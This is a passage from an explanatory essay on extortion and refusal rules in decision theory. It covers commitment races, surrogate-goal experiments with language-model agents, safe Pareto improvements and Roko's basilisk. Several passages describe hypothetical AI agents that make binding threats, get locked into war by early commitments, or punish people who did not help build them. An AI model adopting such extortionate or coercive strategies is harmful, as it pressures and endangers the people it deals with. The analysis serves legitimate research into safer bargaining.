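| He keeps quiet | Baron 10, countess −10 | Baron 0, countess 0 |

The baron can choose among four plans: always reveal the affair, never reveal it, reveal it only if she pays, or reveal it only if she doesn't. He works out how she would respond to each, assuming that she knows his plan and treats it as fixed. She pays only under the last plan, which brings him 10. None of the others brings him more than 0, so he blackmails her.

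Armstrong says the baron has a "superior epistemic vantage". His plan depends on her choice, while she takes his plan as a fact she cannot influence. Two people cannot both have this advantage over each other. Armstrong admits the argument is simplified, and that the programs he sketches for the two players could get stuck in endless loops against other opponents.

The model shows how the baron can profit from a threat that would hurt him to carry out, but it does not distinguish threats from offers. Armstrong notes that the predictor in Newcomb's problem has the same advantage over the player, yet the predictor is offering her $1,000,000. A shop with fixed prices has much the same advantage over its customers.

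His later post *Extortion and trade negotiations* adds the missing comparison. Let t be the value of an outcome to the threatener and v its value to the target. The possible outcomes are the default without any threat (D), surrender (S), a threat that he carries out (C), and a threat that he abandons after she resists (N). The demand is extortion if

- S is the best of the four outcomes for the threatener;
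- v(S) < v(D), so the target would rather never have received the demand than comply with it;
- t(C) < t(N) and t(C) < t(D), so carrying out the threat costs him something;
- v(C) < v(D), so the threat would leave her worse off than the default.

The arsonist meets all four conditions, but the mechanic doesn't. Paying $1,000 for a repaired car is better for the owner than the default, and if the mechanic left, she would be no worse off than if he had never come. People negotiating a trade also threaten to walk away, but that normally returns both sides to the default.

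This definition works only when the parties agree on the default. During the Cuban missile crisis, as Armstrong describes it, the Americans took the default to be a Cuba without nuclear missiles. The Soviets thought countries could station missiles on their allies' territory, as the United States had done in Turkey. If one man has all the food and another all the water, both will die without a trade, but it seems odd to use their deaths as the default when neither would let that happen.

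A photographer who catches an adulterous couple and sells them the pictures clearly seems to be a blackmailer. But Armstrong asks whether he still is one if the couple happened to be in the background of a picture of something else, or if he spends his time where affairs are likely because he can't make a living anywhere else.

Even an agreed default can put sharp dealing in the same category as extortion. Suppose a collector has one of a pair of vases and would pay $500 for the other, which is in a shop for $20. A dealer who knows this buys it first and asks her for $200. She would have been $480 better off buying it from the shop, but is only $300 better off if she pays him. If he keeps the vase, he loses his $20. His demand meets all four conditions. But if she would never have found the shop, the default is that she gets no vase, and his offer benefits her. Applying the definition therefore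 requires knowing whether she would have found the shop.

Armstrong thinks choosing some default matters more than choosing the right one, because people can adjust their behaviour once they know the default. This argument suits a refusal rule, since threateners have to be able to predict what the rule covers. It is less useful to a target who must adopt a rule before the other side has accepted any default.

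### Rules that cover too much or too little

A rule can cover so much that the target loses useful trades, or so little that threateners can present their demands as offers. Suppose the car owner's rule covers threats but makes an exception for repairs. Someone could break her car at night and return in the morning as a mechanic, so she would be paying people to create the damage they offer to repair. An insurance company sells protection against fires it doesn't start, but a protection racket has to start some fires, or at least show that it could.

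Suppose the car has a 10% chance of breaking down by itself each year. If the owner refuses every demand, she gives up $9,000 each time it breaks down, or $900 a year on average. If she allows an exception for repairs, saboteurs will sometimes collect $1,000 from her. The exception is worth having as long as the chance of sabotage is below 90% a year, assuming it happens at most once a year.

If repairs cost $9,000, refusing them costs her only $100 a year on average, and the exception is worth having only if the chance of sabotage is below about 1.1%. When the price is high, she gains less from an honest mechanic, and a dishonest one has more reason to break the car. She might therefore accept cheap offers readily but investigate expensive ones before paying.

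The history of a demand can matter more than its wording. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Jones disapproves of what Smith watches on television, and Smith offers to change it if Jones pays him. At least one account of coercion counts this offer as coercive. If Smith has always watched these programmes and would keep watching them anyway, paying him may be a reasonable trade. If he started only because he heard that Jones pays people to stop, a policy of paying will encourage others to do the same.

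A powerful buyer is harder to classify. In a discussion of *Extortion beats brinksmanship, but the audience matters*, Armstrong considers a supplier who will go out of business unless Walmart buys from it. He thinks "I won't buy from you" then means much the same as "I will ruin you", although Walmart has every right to buy elsewhere. In his example, no supplier would go below $10 and checking a new one costs $1, so buying from a new supplier would cost Walmart at least $11. Walmart still publicly refuses an offer of $10.50, giving up at least 50 cents to frighten other suppliers into lowering their prices.

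The reader who had raised the case disagreed, because Walmart loses nothing by refusing if it can find another adequate supplier. They disagree partly about whether Walmart sacrifices anything to build its reputation. Even if it does, a supplier that refuses on principle may lose its only customer. Similar problems arise whenever two sides would gain from a trade but disagree about how to divide the gain, since each can describe the other's price as a threat.

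### Threats of self-harm

In the cases so far, the threatener has proposed to harm the target or a hostage, but a person can also threaten to harm himself. The philosopher Johann Frick describes Jones, a man with no dependants or friends, who comes to a householder's door with a pistol and credibly threatens to kill himself unless the householder gives him $20. Frick argues that the householder is morally required to pay, because $20 is a trivial price for preventing a terrible outcome.

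On the other side, one can argue that a rational adult is responsible for protecting his own interests when nothing stops him from doing so. Jones can save his life without giving anything up by putting the pistol away, and his refusal to do so does not make the householder responsible for saving him. The householder may pay him but has no duty to. The same reasoning applies to a neighbour who threatens to smash his own expensive car unless someone mows his lawn.

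This argument does not apply if Jones threatens to kill Smith, because Smith cannot protect himself by deciding to. It also does not apply if Jones has locked himself into a bomb that only the $20 can disarm, or if he has already shot himself and needs help. The argument also assumes that Jones is mentally well. Someone who is suicidal or cannot think clearly has serious difficulty looking after himself, and other people do have a duty to help him.

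A refusal rule based on deterrence divides these cases differently. If the householder values Jones's life and Smith's at $1,000,000 each, both threats have the same ratio of demand to harm, $20 to $1,000,000. Refusing is then worthwhile only if fewer than one in 50,000 such threats would still come despite the rule. Thirty refusals would save $600, far too little to make up for one death.

But a rational Jones should be much easier to deter when his own life is at stake. If he also values it at $1,000,000 and is bound to carry out the threat, he should make it only if he is more than 99.998% sure of getting the $20. He might get a long prison sentence for killing Smith, but he would survive.

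People who threaten to kill themselves despite such odds are therefore unlikely to be calculating extortionists. Someone who is really prepared to die over $20 is probably not mentally well. A refusal rule could reasonably cover the neighbour who threatens to smash his own car, but applying it to suicide threats would mostly mean refusing people who need help.

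## What happens when the threatener commits first or ignores the rule

A refusal rule works because the kidnapper takes it into account when deciding what to do. But he can also commit in advance to abduct someone and to kill the hostage if the family refuses to pay, whatever he expects the family to do. The family then has to take his rule into account when deciding whether to pay.

### A game between two rules

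Suppose the family and the kidnapper each choose a rule before learning the other's. The family's rule is either to pay or to refuse. The kidnapper's rule is either to threaten every family or to threaten only those who would pay, and he can find out without effort who would pay. This game extends the earlier kidnapping example and is not a published result.

| | Family pays | Family refuses |
|---|---|---|
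| Kidnapper always threatens | Kidnapper +$80,000, family −$100,000 | Kidnapper −$30,000, family −$1,000,000 |
| Kidnapper threatens only payers | Kidnapper +$80,000, family −$100,000 | Kidnapper $0, family $0 |

Two outcomes are stable. If the kidnapper always threatens and the family pays, the family would lose another $900,000 by switching to refusal, and the kidnapper would gain nothing by threatening only families that pay. If the family refuses and the kidnapper threatens only families that pay, the family would lose $100,000 by starting to pay, and the kidnapper would lose $30,000 by starting to threaten families that refuse.

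The table seems to favour the family. Always threatening never earns the kidnapper more than threatening only payers, and it earns him less against a family that refuses. If he thinks there is even a 1% chance of refusal, the selective rule earns him $300 more on average. The family has no rule that does at least as well against both kinds of kidnapper, because paying is better against one who always threatens and refusing is better against one who threatens only payers.

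Because of this asymmetry, a kidnapper who knows which families have already committed to refusing should leave them alone. A gang that threatened them anyway would make less money than a selective gang in the same town.

A family's rule against paying is less likely to deter a threatener who must spend money to learn about it. If learning a family's rule costs him $3,000, checking is worthwhile only when more than 10% of families refuse. In a town where almost everyone pays, it is cheaper to threaten everyone, and the few families that refuse suffer as a result.

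If the family will see the kidnapper's rule before choosing its own, he does better by committing to always threaten. The family's best reply is then to pay, and he makes $80,000. If he commits to threatening selectively, its best reply is to refuse, and he makes nothing. The family also benefits from committing first, because an unbreakable refusal saves it $100,000.

The table also omits a more flexible family, which refuses responsive kidnappers but pays any who would threaten it regardless. A selective kidnapper stays away from this family, so it does as well against him as a family that always refuses. Against an unresponsive kidnapper, it loses $100,000 instead of $1,000,000. The flexible family therefore never does worse than one that always refuses, as long as the kidnapper's rule is fixed. But a kidnapper who always threatens earns $80,000 from flexible families, while a selective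 one earns nothing from them, so the asymmetry that seemed to protect the family is gone. Each side does better by being flexible when the other's rule is fixed, but that flexibility gives the other side a reason to be rigid.

### Whether either side has the advantage in principle

A LessWrong contributor reached a similar conclusion without using payoffs. When another reader asked whether he thought precommitment could not protect anyone from blackmail, he replied that if he could prove that, he could also prove the opposite. In any story where the target escapes by reasoning one step further than the blackmailer, one can swap the roles. An abstract solution therefore has to be symmetric.

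He then guessed, with much less confidence, that two extremely capable agents would see that simulating each other forever was a waste and would settle on a compromise. If each could threaten the other, they might trade. If only one could make threats, it might make half the threats it could, and the other might give in every time. He disliked this result but did not think his dislike was a reason to reject it.

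The swap shows that cleverness alone does not favour the target, but one side may still have an advantage in a particular case. In the kidnapping game, a clash costs the family $1,000,000 and the kidnapper $30,000, so he has less to lose. But a family can adopt its rule years before any kidnapper has heard of it. *Factors of extortion scenarios* considers agents who can read each other's source code and finds no obvious solution there either. The threatener might give up after foreseeing a refusal, but the target might instead foresee a binding threat and give in.

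A target can try to deter the threatener with a counterthreat. In an example from the same essay, Alice can press a button that costs her $500 and destroys $10,000 of Bob's money. Bob has a button that costs him $1,000 and destroys $2,000 of hers. If he is certain to respond by pressing it, carrying out her threat costs her $2,500 instead of $500, although he also loses $11,000 instead of $10,000. The essay suggests that people find it easier to commit to retaliation than to extortion. But Alice still has to believe that Bob will spend $1,000 on revenge after losing $10,000, and she may have committed to her threat before she learned about his button.

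### Commitment races

If the side that commits first gets what it wants, both sides have a reason to hurry, which creates a commitment race. Kokotajlo (2019) argues in *The "Commitment Races" problem* that such races can end in disaster.

The agents he has in mind choose acts only for their expected consequences and ignore how their options arose, even if someone created those options out of malice. He calls them both bullies and cowards because they threaten anyone who seems likely to give in, and they give in to believable threats themselves. Concern for reputation usually restrains them. A calculating schoolchild, for example, will refuse to hand over his lunch money if he expects that giving in will attract more bullies. But when the stakes in a single encounter are high enough, concern for reputation may not be enough to restrain these agents.

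The standard illustration is the game of Chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who throws his steering wheel out of the window wins if the other driver sees him do it in time to swerve, but if both drivers do this at once, they crash.

The same can happen in the kidnapping game even if both sides act reasonably given their beliefs. Suppose the family thinks that 5% of kidnappers have bound themselves to threaten regardless. Refusing then costs it $50,000 on average, compared with $100,000 for paying, so it binds itself to refuse. The kidnapper thinks that half of all families will pay. He expects to gain $25,000 from a binding threat, so he binds himself too. By the time they learn of each other's commitments, neither can back down, and the hostage dies.

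Waiting to learn more would have prevented this, but the side that waits gives the other power over it. Martín Soto, who has worked on the theory of updateless agents, illustrates this with the game of Chicken. A driver could watch his opponent and drive straight on only if the opponent swerves. He would never crash, but an opponent who knew his plan would never swerve. Working out that the opponent is probably reckless can have the same effect as watching him. Updateless reasoning therefore faces a trade-off between learning and commitment, and in this game the driver who stops thinking first has the advantage.

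For Kokotajlo, who is "first" in such a race depends on the order in which the agents learn about each other and make their choices, not on the dates when they act. Suppose a gang binds itself in January and a family decides in June to refuse. If the gang chose its victim by predicting how the family would reason in June, and would have given up had it predicted a refusal, then the family's reasoning comes first in this sense, because the gang's plan depends on it. But if the family decided by working out what the gang must have done in January, the gang comes first. When each tries to predict the other, the dates don't determine who is first.

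Agents who commit early also know less when they commit. Kokotajlo imagines two artificial intelligences that, before meeting, each commit to resisting bullying and punishing it heavily. One counts any demand above the Nash bargaining solution as bullying, and the other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. When they meet years later, their commitments lock them into war.

Two respectable definitions of a fair division can give different answers. For example, two towns might have to share 100 truckloads of water, where Town A can use all of it but Town B can use no more than 50. The Nash solution maximises the product of the two sides' gains, which gives each town 50. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each side the same fraction of the most it could get, which is about 67 for A and 33 for B. If A has committed to fight for 67 and B for 50, their claims add up to 117 truckloads, and each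 town thinks the other is trying to coerce it into accepting less than its fair share.

Kokotajlo argues that even intelligent agents who see this coming may commit while they are still too ignorant to do it well. They would all benefit from thinking longer, but each gains by committing sooner. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, an online essay about artificial superintelligence, denies that there is any such time pressure. One of the few deadlines it accepts is the moment when a player reads and verifies the others' commitments. Until then, a player could think for as long as it liked. That would help if an agent could think about bargaining in general without learning what its opponents are likely to do. Soto doubts that it can, since an agent learns something about how others will behave even from basic game theory.

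### Refusing some of the time

Yudkowsky does not think that sensible agents would get into such races at all. In his view, commitment races happen only between agents who behave like idiots when they meet someone who seems committed. He explains this with the division of $10. He thinks $5 each is fair, but the other player demands $6 and threatens to leave them both with nothing. Instead of always accepting or always refusing, Yudkowsky would accept with a probability slightly below 5/6. The other player then gets slightly less than

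5/6 × $6 = $5

on average, so he does no better than if he had asked for a fair share. Committing himself earlier doesn't help him, because the answer depends only on the size of his demand.

For a demand of d dollars, the probability of acceptance has to be just below 5/d. The table gives the limiting values.

| Demand | Chance of acceptance | Average for the one who demands | Average for the one who answers |
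|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | 100% | $5.00 | $5.00 |
| $6 | 83% | $5.00 | $3.33 |
| $8 | 63% | $5.00 | $1.25 |
| $9 | 56% | $5.00 | $0.56 |

Someone who gave in to a demand for $9 would keep $1, so answering this way costs 44 cents on average, but it removes any reason to demand $9.

The method also applies to ransoms, although Yudkowsky's example does not concern them. To the family, a kidnapper's fair profit is zero. He needs a better than 27% chance of payment to profit from a $100,000 demand, so the family can pay slightly less often than that and kidnapping will still lose money. If a kidnapper ignores the rule and takes a hostage anyway, the hostage now has about a one in four chance of coming home, and the family's expected loss falls from $1,000,000 to about $755,000. The rule remains worth having as long as fewer than about 13% of threats would be made regardless of it, compared with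 10% for always refusing.

That modest improvement requires precision. If the kidnapper asks for $500,000, the family must pay less than 6% of the time. It must also convince him that it will leave the decision to chance. A family with the ransom note in front of it would rather pay for certain, so a randomised rule needs a commitment or an updateless way of reasoning just as much as an absolute one does. A randomised rule is also harder to verify, because a family that pays can always claim that the dice came out in the hostage's favour, whereas any payment clearly breaks a promise never to pay.

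Kokotajlo agreed with most of this. He had defined bullies and cowards narrowly enough to exclude someone who turns down $4 to stop the other player from profiting. He worries that people might build artificial agents that do fit the definitions. An engineer who asked experts for a theory of rationality today would get causal decision theory, evidential decision theory or the standard game theorist's advice to give the best response to one's opponent, and an agent following that advice accepts the $4.

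Wei Dai, who proposed UDT, doubts there is a good solution even in theory. He has thought about the problem on and off since 2009 without much progress, and says others got stuck in about the same place. Yudkowsky has said what he would do in one game, but Dai does not know how to turn that into a general decision theory, even an informal one. Dai finds it just as plausible that everyone will try to win the races to commit first by being as clever as they can, or that there will be a messy mixture of racing and trading. Yudkowsky conceded that he cannot resolve a structural problem. He said he was describing properties a solution should have, and did not claim to have derived one.

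Soto raised this objection in reply to a reader who proposed a similar strategy for Chicken, which was to drive straight at a committed opponent often enough to make him regret committing. Soto asked why anyone would want to do this after learning that the opponent will not swerve, unless they valued fairness for its own sake. The usual answer is that a reputation for doing it discourages people from committing in the first place. But Soto also asked why an opponent should go along with this, when he could adopt a rule of punishing anyone whose idea of fairness is too far from his own. Whether the strategy works then depends on what each side believed about the other at the start.

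Suppose the player who demands $6 sincerely believes he deserves it because he did more of the work. He won't lower his demand just because it is sometimes refused. One time in six, both players get nothing, so between them they lose $1.67 on average. That is much better than certain conflict, and the loss shrinks as their ideas of fairness get closer. But if he regards the refusals as bullying and has bound himself to punish them, the loss could be far larger than the $10 they were dividing. Kidnappers may hold such views too. For example, an armed group that thinks of ransom as a tax on foreigners will not agree that its fair share is zero.

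The threatener can also use the target's own argument and commit never to compromise, since he may reason that he will lose bargaining power if he compromises whenever someone resists. Carrying out the threat against a target who has committed to refusing then gains him nothing, but he adopted the rule because he expected it to benefit him on average. Kokotajlo accepts that such people can still make a target who never gives in suffer terribly, even though they cannot exploit her. He is moderately hopeful that there will be few of them, since aggressive commitments are worthwhile only when enough other agents are expected to yield.

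### Threatening something harmless

Since no one can rule out a clash between two commitments, some researchers have looked for ways to make clashes less harmful. One proposal is to require a waiting period before any commitment becomes binding, so that each side can see the others' commitments and withdraw its own. Its proposer acknowledges that this creates new races over who decides what at the end of the period.

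Another option is for the target to adopt an extra goal, so that threateners have something harmless to threaten. Caspar Oesterheld proposed this in unpublished work in 2016 while at the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research organisation, and Tobias Baumann named the idea "surrogate goals" in 2017, according to the centre's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*. In *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, Baumann compares the added goal to a "honeypot" that draws threats away from what the target really cares about.

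*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) describes how a surrogate goal would work. Bob has handed his business decisions to an AI agent. A competitor, Alice, says she will spend $100 on advertisements attacking his business unless the agent withdraws the business from the local market. To prepare for such a threat, Bob tells the agent to care exactly as much about Alice burning $100 of her own money as about her spending it on the advertisements. Alice can now threaten to burn the money instead. This threat costs her the same and is just as likely to work, but if the agent refuses and she carries it out, Bob loses nothing.

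Suppose that leaving the market would cost Bob $2,000 and bring Alice $2,000, that the advertisements would cost him $10,000, and that his agent gives in to 60% of such threats.

| Alice's threat | Alice's average result | Bob's average result |
|---|---|---|
| To run the advertisements | +$1,160 | −$5,200 |
| To burn $100 | +$1,160 | −$1,200 |

With a surrogate goal, Bob gains $4,000 on average and doesn't need to estimate how likely Alice is to threaten him. Alice loses nothing, so she has no reason to commit before he does. A refusal rule gives her a reason because it takes away her profit.

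The agent must respond to both threats in the same way. If it realises that burning money is harmless and gives in to only 50% of those threats, Alice expects $950 from threatening to burn money and goes back to threatening to advertise. If it gives in more often than before, Bob loses his market more often. Even if the agent treats both threats identically, Alice has no reason to prefer the harmless one. Bob could give her a reason by making his agent slightly more likely to refuse threats to advertise. If it gave in to 58% of them, Alice would expect only $1,118 from making one. But if she had never heard of the surrogate goal, she would still threaten to advertise, and the agent would refuse somewhat more often than Bob wanted.

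Alice must also believe that the agent has the new goal. Baumann adds in *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* that the two sides may not know how attractive each threat is to the other. If Alice can secretly get the advertisements for $50, Bob cannot tell that burning $100 is no longer an equal substitute.

Oesterheld and colleagues tested whether language models can treat a threat to burn money like an ordinary threat. They used GPT-4 to write 101 scenarios, which they checked and corrected by hand. Each scenario had an ordinary threat, an equally expensive threat to burn money, and a pointless threat, such as spending the money on baking pineapple pizzas. They asked the models for 20 answers per threat and measured how often the models gave in.

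Simply explaining the surrogate goal to a model worked badly. Training a model on suitable answers worked best, and a three-step procedure came close. First, the model decides whether someone is threatening to burn money. If so, it rewrites the scenario with the ordinary threat that the person would otherwise have made. Finally, the model answers the rewritten threat in a fresh copy of the conversation that doesn't mention surrogate goals. At that point it doesn't know that the real threat is harmless, so this knowledge can't influence its answer.

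The three-step procedure also had the fewest side effects. The researchers wrote 1,216 further scenarios in which money might burn for other reasons, to check that the models had not started saving banknotes in general. The procedure changed the models' choices by roughly 1–5 percentage points, compared with about 9 for the trained models.

The models date from 2023 and 2024, so newer ones may do better. A more important limit is that nobody played Alice, so the experiments show that a model can respond to both threats alike, but not that a threatener would notice this, believe it and switch threats.

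Surrogate goals would also do little against some kidnappers. They don't reduce the number of threats or the amount that targets pay, and a captor who wants the hostage dead won't accept a substitute. The substitute threat must also cost the threatener at least as much as the original. If a kidnapper could threaten to burn $10,000 without abducting anyone, he would save the $20,000 cost of the abduction, and many more people would make such threats.

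### Keeping the contest and softening the crash

Surrogate goals are an example of a safe Pareto improvement, which is a change in how the parties will act that leaves each of them at least as well off, whatever would have happened otherwise. For example, two countries about to fight over a territory could instead hold a lottery that gives each the same chance of getting the territory as it had of winning the war. They would have to agree on the odds, but not on who deserves the territory.

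*Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) shows how two players can avoid even that. In its example, a version of Chicken, the second player can also concede, which gives the first player 8 and the second player 0. The second player would never concede, because swerving is always better for him. Before playing, both sign a binding agreement that each will write "dare" or "swerve" on a piece of paper. The agreement also fixes what they then do and what one pays the other.

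| What they write (first, second player) | Payoffs in ordinary Chicken | Payoffs under the agreement | How the agreement produces them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dare, dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 | A lottery with a 5/12 chance of a crash; otherwise both swerve |
| Dare, swerve | 5, 1 | 5, 3 | Second player concedes and receives 3 |
| Swerve, dare | 1, 5 | 3, 5 | Second player concedes and receives 5 |
| Swerve, swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 | Second player concedes and receives 4 |

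Every payoff under the agreement is half the original payoff plus 2.5. The players therefore face the same strategic choice, and each should expect the other to write whatever he would have done on the road. A player who was sure he would win still expects to win. No result is worse for either player, and a double "dare" gives each a payoff of −2 instead of −9.

A crash is still possible under the agreement. If the agreement made the crash milder without changing the other payoffs, daring would become more tempting, and a player who had expected the other to swerve might refuse to sign. The threat has to stay frightening enough that no one's behaviour changes.

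Sauerberg and Oesterheld find that allowing payments between the players makes such improvements much more common in randomly generated games. If the players can also sell outside investors a contract that depends on the result, improvements exist in nearly every game in which one side's gain isn't always the other's loss. *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria (2025)* extends the approach from changes that are better for all the players to changes that are better by any chosen ranking of outcomes. These methods assume that people play two games with the same structure in the same way, and both sides must sign the agreement before the contest. Countries might do that, but a family can't negotiate with a kidnapper who hasn't yet chosen his victim.

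### Commitments that depend on the other side's

The parties don't have to sign anything together if each can make a commitment that depends on the other's. In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024) study players who each submit a computer program to act for them, and each program can read the other before acting.

In one example, two assistants have to choose a time for their employers to meet. The first slot is worth 3 to one employer and 1 to the other, the second is worth 1 and 3, and the third is worth 1 to each. If the assistants name different slots, there is no meeting and both employers get 0. This can happen if each employer expects the other to yield and submits a program that always insists on the slot that employer prefers.

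The researchers add a second stage. Each program contains its original plan and a list of acceptable replacements for a failed outcome. If the two programs have the same form, each works out what would happen if both followed their original plans. If that result is wasteful and both lists name the same improvement, the programs carry it out. Otherwise, they follow their original plans. Two employers who each insist on their own slot, but would both accept the third slot over no meeting, then get a payoff of 1 each.

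An employer loses nothing by adding this stage, provided the other side does not respond by bargaining harder. The employers could still disagree about which improvement to accept, so the researchers let each program name a set of acceptable results, which may depend on the other program's set. They prove that, under fairly mild assumptions about what the employers believe, each is willing to use a program that guarantees both employers a minimum payoff. Each employer's minimum is the lowest payoff that employer could get from any result that can't be improved for one without hurting the other. That minimum is 1 for each employer in the meeting game.

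The condition about bargaining harder is difficult to meet in a kidnapping. After a clash, the family would prefer the hostage's release to his death, and so would the kidnapper, who would save $10,000. But if the family could read in the kidnapper's program that he releases the hostage when it refuses to pay, it would always refuse, so he would not submit that program.

The researchers' guarantee suggests a different bargain, although they don't discuss ransoms. With the demand fixed at $100,000, the family's worst outcome without waste is paying it, and the kidnapper's worst outcome without waste after an abduction is releasing the hostage for nothing. Both could therefore accept that if the family refuses, it gives $100,000 to a charity the kidnapper cares nothing about, and he releases the hostage. Refusing would then cost the family as much as paying, so it would have no new reason to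 refuse, and the hostage would live. Deterrence would be slightly weaker, because a failed kidnapping would cost the kidnapper $20,000 instead of $30,000, and he would go ahead if he saw a 20% chance of payment.

This works only if each side can read the other's commitment exactly and be sure it will be carried out as written. DiGiovanni and colleagues mention contracts that execute automatically on a blockchain, and national climate laws that take effect only if other countries pass similar ones. A kidnapper who has left the hostage with an accomplice and put himself out of reach has nothing comparable to show the family, who cannot inspect the accomplice's orders.

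## Threateners who do not exist yet

A kidnapper may commit to his threat before the family adopts a rule of refusal, and then the rule comes too late. A threatener who has not been created yet cannot commit first, because any rule the target adopts today will predate him.

In July 2010, a LessWrong contributor writing as Roko argued that a threatener who does not exist yet could put pressure on people living now. Readers called the argument Roko's basilisk, after the legendary reptile that kills with a glance. They broadly rejected it at the time, and LessWrong's article on it says that scepticism has grown since. The argument is an example of acausal extortion, a supposed threat that works only through the target's reasoning about an agent who cannot communicate with or affect them.

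Roko imagined a powerful, benevolent AI that would want people to have built it sooner. He suggested that it might punish those who had known about dangers to humanity's survival but had not given all they could to reduce them. *A few misconceptions surrounding Roko's basilisk* points out that he meant this as a reason not to build the kind of AI that Yudkowsky, LessWrong's founder, then had in mind. Yudkowsky deleted Roko's post and banned the topic for several years, which led many outsiders to think that he and his readers believed the argument. He later wrote that he had never thought Roko was right, but had feared that some unknown variant might be harmful.

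The idea has distressed some people. Raemon, a LessWrong moderator, reports in *Worrying less about acausal extortion* (2023) that about once a month a new user turns up worried about it. Raemon is confident that such threats don't work on humans. He thinks persistent worry usually comes from anxiety, which sleep, exercise, friends or a therapist may relieve better than more argument. Raemon knows roughly 100 people who take the underlying decision theory seriously and are not worried.

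### What Alice would have to know

LessWrong's article explains the logic with two agents, Alice, who lives now, and Bob, who will exist later. If Alice leaves Bob a large sum of money, his program will make him do things she would like. Otherwise, it will make him do things she would dislike. Alice knows his program exactly and is certain that he will exist.

The story can use the figures from the kidnapping example. Suppose Alice owns a wood and would pay up to $1,000,000 to keep it standing after her death. Bob is a program that will one day manage her land. He will cut down the wood, at a cost to himself of $10,000, unless she leaves him $100,000 in her will.

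For the threat to work, Alice has to know

- that Bob will exist and control the wood;
- what he wants from her;
- that he will fell the wood if she refuses and spare it if she pays;
- that he will be able to tell which she did.

Bob also has to know that she worked all this out, because if she had never thought about him, felling the wood could not have influenced her will.

If Alice is certain of all four points, paying costs her $100,000 and refusing costs her $1,000,000. She should then pay under both CDT and EDT, like a family that has received a ransom note. If she isn't certain, she should pay only if doing so reduces the danger by more than ten percentage points, which is also the family's threshold. If she thinks there is only a 5% chance that Bob will ever exist, she should refuse even if she is sure of everything else.

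Alice writes her will decades before anyone writes Bob's program, but that doesn't mean she has committed first. If she predicts what Bob will do, treats it as fixed and chooses her best reply, her decision depends on his program. She is then in the same position as the countess in *The Blackmail Equation*, who treats the baron's plan as something she cannot influence.

### Why Bob has little reason to carry out the threat

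By the time Bob exists, he either has Alice's $100,000 or he doesn't. Felling the wood would cost him $10,000 and bring him nothing. A kidnapper whose demand has failed faces the same choice, but he could have bound himself before the family decided, for example by leaving the hostage with an accomplice. Bob could not, because he did not exist until after Alice decided. If he follows CDT, he will leave the wood alone, and Alice, who knows his program, can predict this.

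If Bob follows CDT, he also would not turn himself into an agent who punishes. He might bind himself to carry out threats against people who have yet to decide, but he would see no point in doing so to influence a decision someone made long ago. In Soares and Fallenstein's retro blackmail case, the system did not bind itself against a prediction based on its original code for the same reason.

Someone else could write the punishment into Bob's program. If that person lives after Alice, he gains as little from it as Bob does. If he is alive while she is making her will, she can treat his demand like any other threatener's.

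But Bob might not follow CDT. If he follows FDT or UDT, he may see his decision and Alice's as linked, because she would be working through an accurate copy of his program when she wrote her will. The woman who stays silent because her clone reasons as she does relies on the same kind of link. In a 2014 statement about Roko's argument, Yudkowsky accepted that most theories in which players like her and her clone cooperate also cast doubt on the simple claim that a future agent has no reason to punish.

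But he pointed out that this Bob would still rather not bear the cost. Bob earns the money by making Alice believe that he will fell the wood, and actually felling it adds nothing unless she can tell a sincere Bob from a bluffing one. Suppose she would pay a sincere Bob with probability p, and that this is higher by k than the probability that she would pay a bluffing one. Sincerity is worthwhile for Bob only if

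k × 100,000 > (1 − p) × 10,000.

If Alice would pay a sincere Bob 20% of the time, k has to be above eight percentage points. If she can't tell a sincere Bob from a bluffing one, k is zero, and Bob saves money by bluffing.

A reader of Raemon's post asked why an AI would not punish people anyway if doing so made them slightly more likely to cooperate. In the example, an increase of one percentage point would bring Bob $1,000 on average and cost him $8,000. But if felling the wood cost him only $100, an increase of about a tenth of a percentage point would be enough. The cost of punishing therefore gives Alice little protection when it is low. She is safe from Bob even then, because her decision does not depend on his real intentions.

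### What no human knows about Bob

Alice's decision could depend on Bob's intentions only if she understood him in great detail. Yudkowsky wrote that, as far as he could see, nobody on Earth, himself included, knew enough to become such a target even if they tried. Two agents must know each other very well to cooperate in this way even when both want to, and Alice has no reason to want Bob's threat to work.

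Raemon adds that vaguely imagining a future AI is not enough to make a specific deal with it. A person would have to simulate it closely, which Raemon guesses might take a brain the size of a planet. Another reader of the post notes that someone can also understand a decision theory thoroughly without following it.

Bob's knowledge of Alice is doubtful too. *Roko's basilisk*, an article from the sceptical website RationalWiki, objects that reconstructing a long-dead person accurately would take an enormous amount of information that no longer exists. Unless Bob knows how Alice reached her decision, he can't tell whether his program influenced it.

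The researcher Andrew Critch, whom Raemon quotes, thinks that agents who cannot communicate could use short proofs about what the other would agree to instead of simulating each other, which would take far less computation. This weakens the point about planet-sized brains, but it gives Alice no way to identify Bob, because a proof about what he will do has to start from his program or something else she knows about him. General reasoning could at most show her what many such agents have in common. Critch expects that to be a set of shared norms, which people might approach through something like ordinary moral philosophy. He also thinks that if humans ever deal with distant superintelligences, it will be with many at once, not with a single one that treats them badly.

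### Refusing someone who can foresee it

Alice could also adopt a refusal rule. In his first reply to Roko in 2010, Yudkowsky said the obvious solution was to accept every such trade that benefits both sides and ignore every attempt at blackmail. If Alice would leave Bob nothing no matter what she learned about his program, a Bob whose plans depend on her reasoning has nothing to gain by threatening her.

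A refusal rule suits this case better than it suits kidnapping. It fails against a kidnapper who has never heard of it or thinks it is a bluff, but Bob's threat requires him to know how Alice reasons. If he knows her well enough for the threat to work, he also knows that she would refuse, and if he doesn't, there is no link between their decisions for him to exploit.

Alice can also decline to think about Bob. A kidnapper can send a ransom note to a family that has never thought about him, but Bob can influence Alice only if she tries to work out what he would do. In 2010, Yudkowsky advised against thinking about distant blackmailers in enough detail to give them a motive, although he doubted that anyone could think about them in that much detail.

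Only one of the four obstacles in the table depends on a refusal rule.

| Obstacle | Does it need a refusal rule? | When it would fail |
|---|---|---|
| Punishing gains Bob nothing once the past is fixed | No | Bob reasons non-causally |
| Bob would rather bluff than pay the cost | No | Alice can tell whether he is bluffing |
| Alice doesn't know Bob's program | No | Each can read the other's program |
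| Alice would refuse, so a threat earns nothing | Yes | Bob ignores refusals, or Alice gives in |

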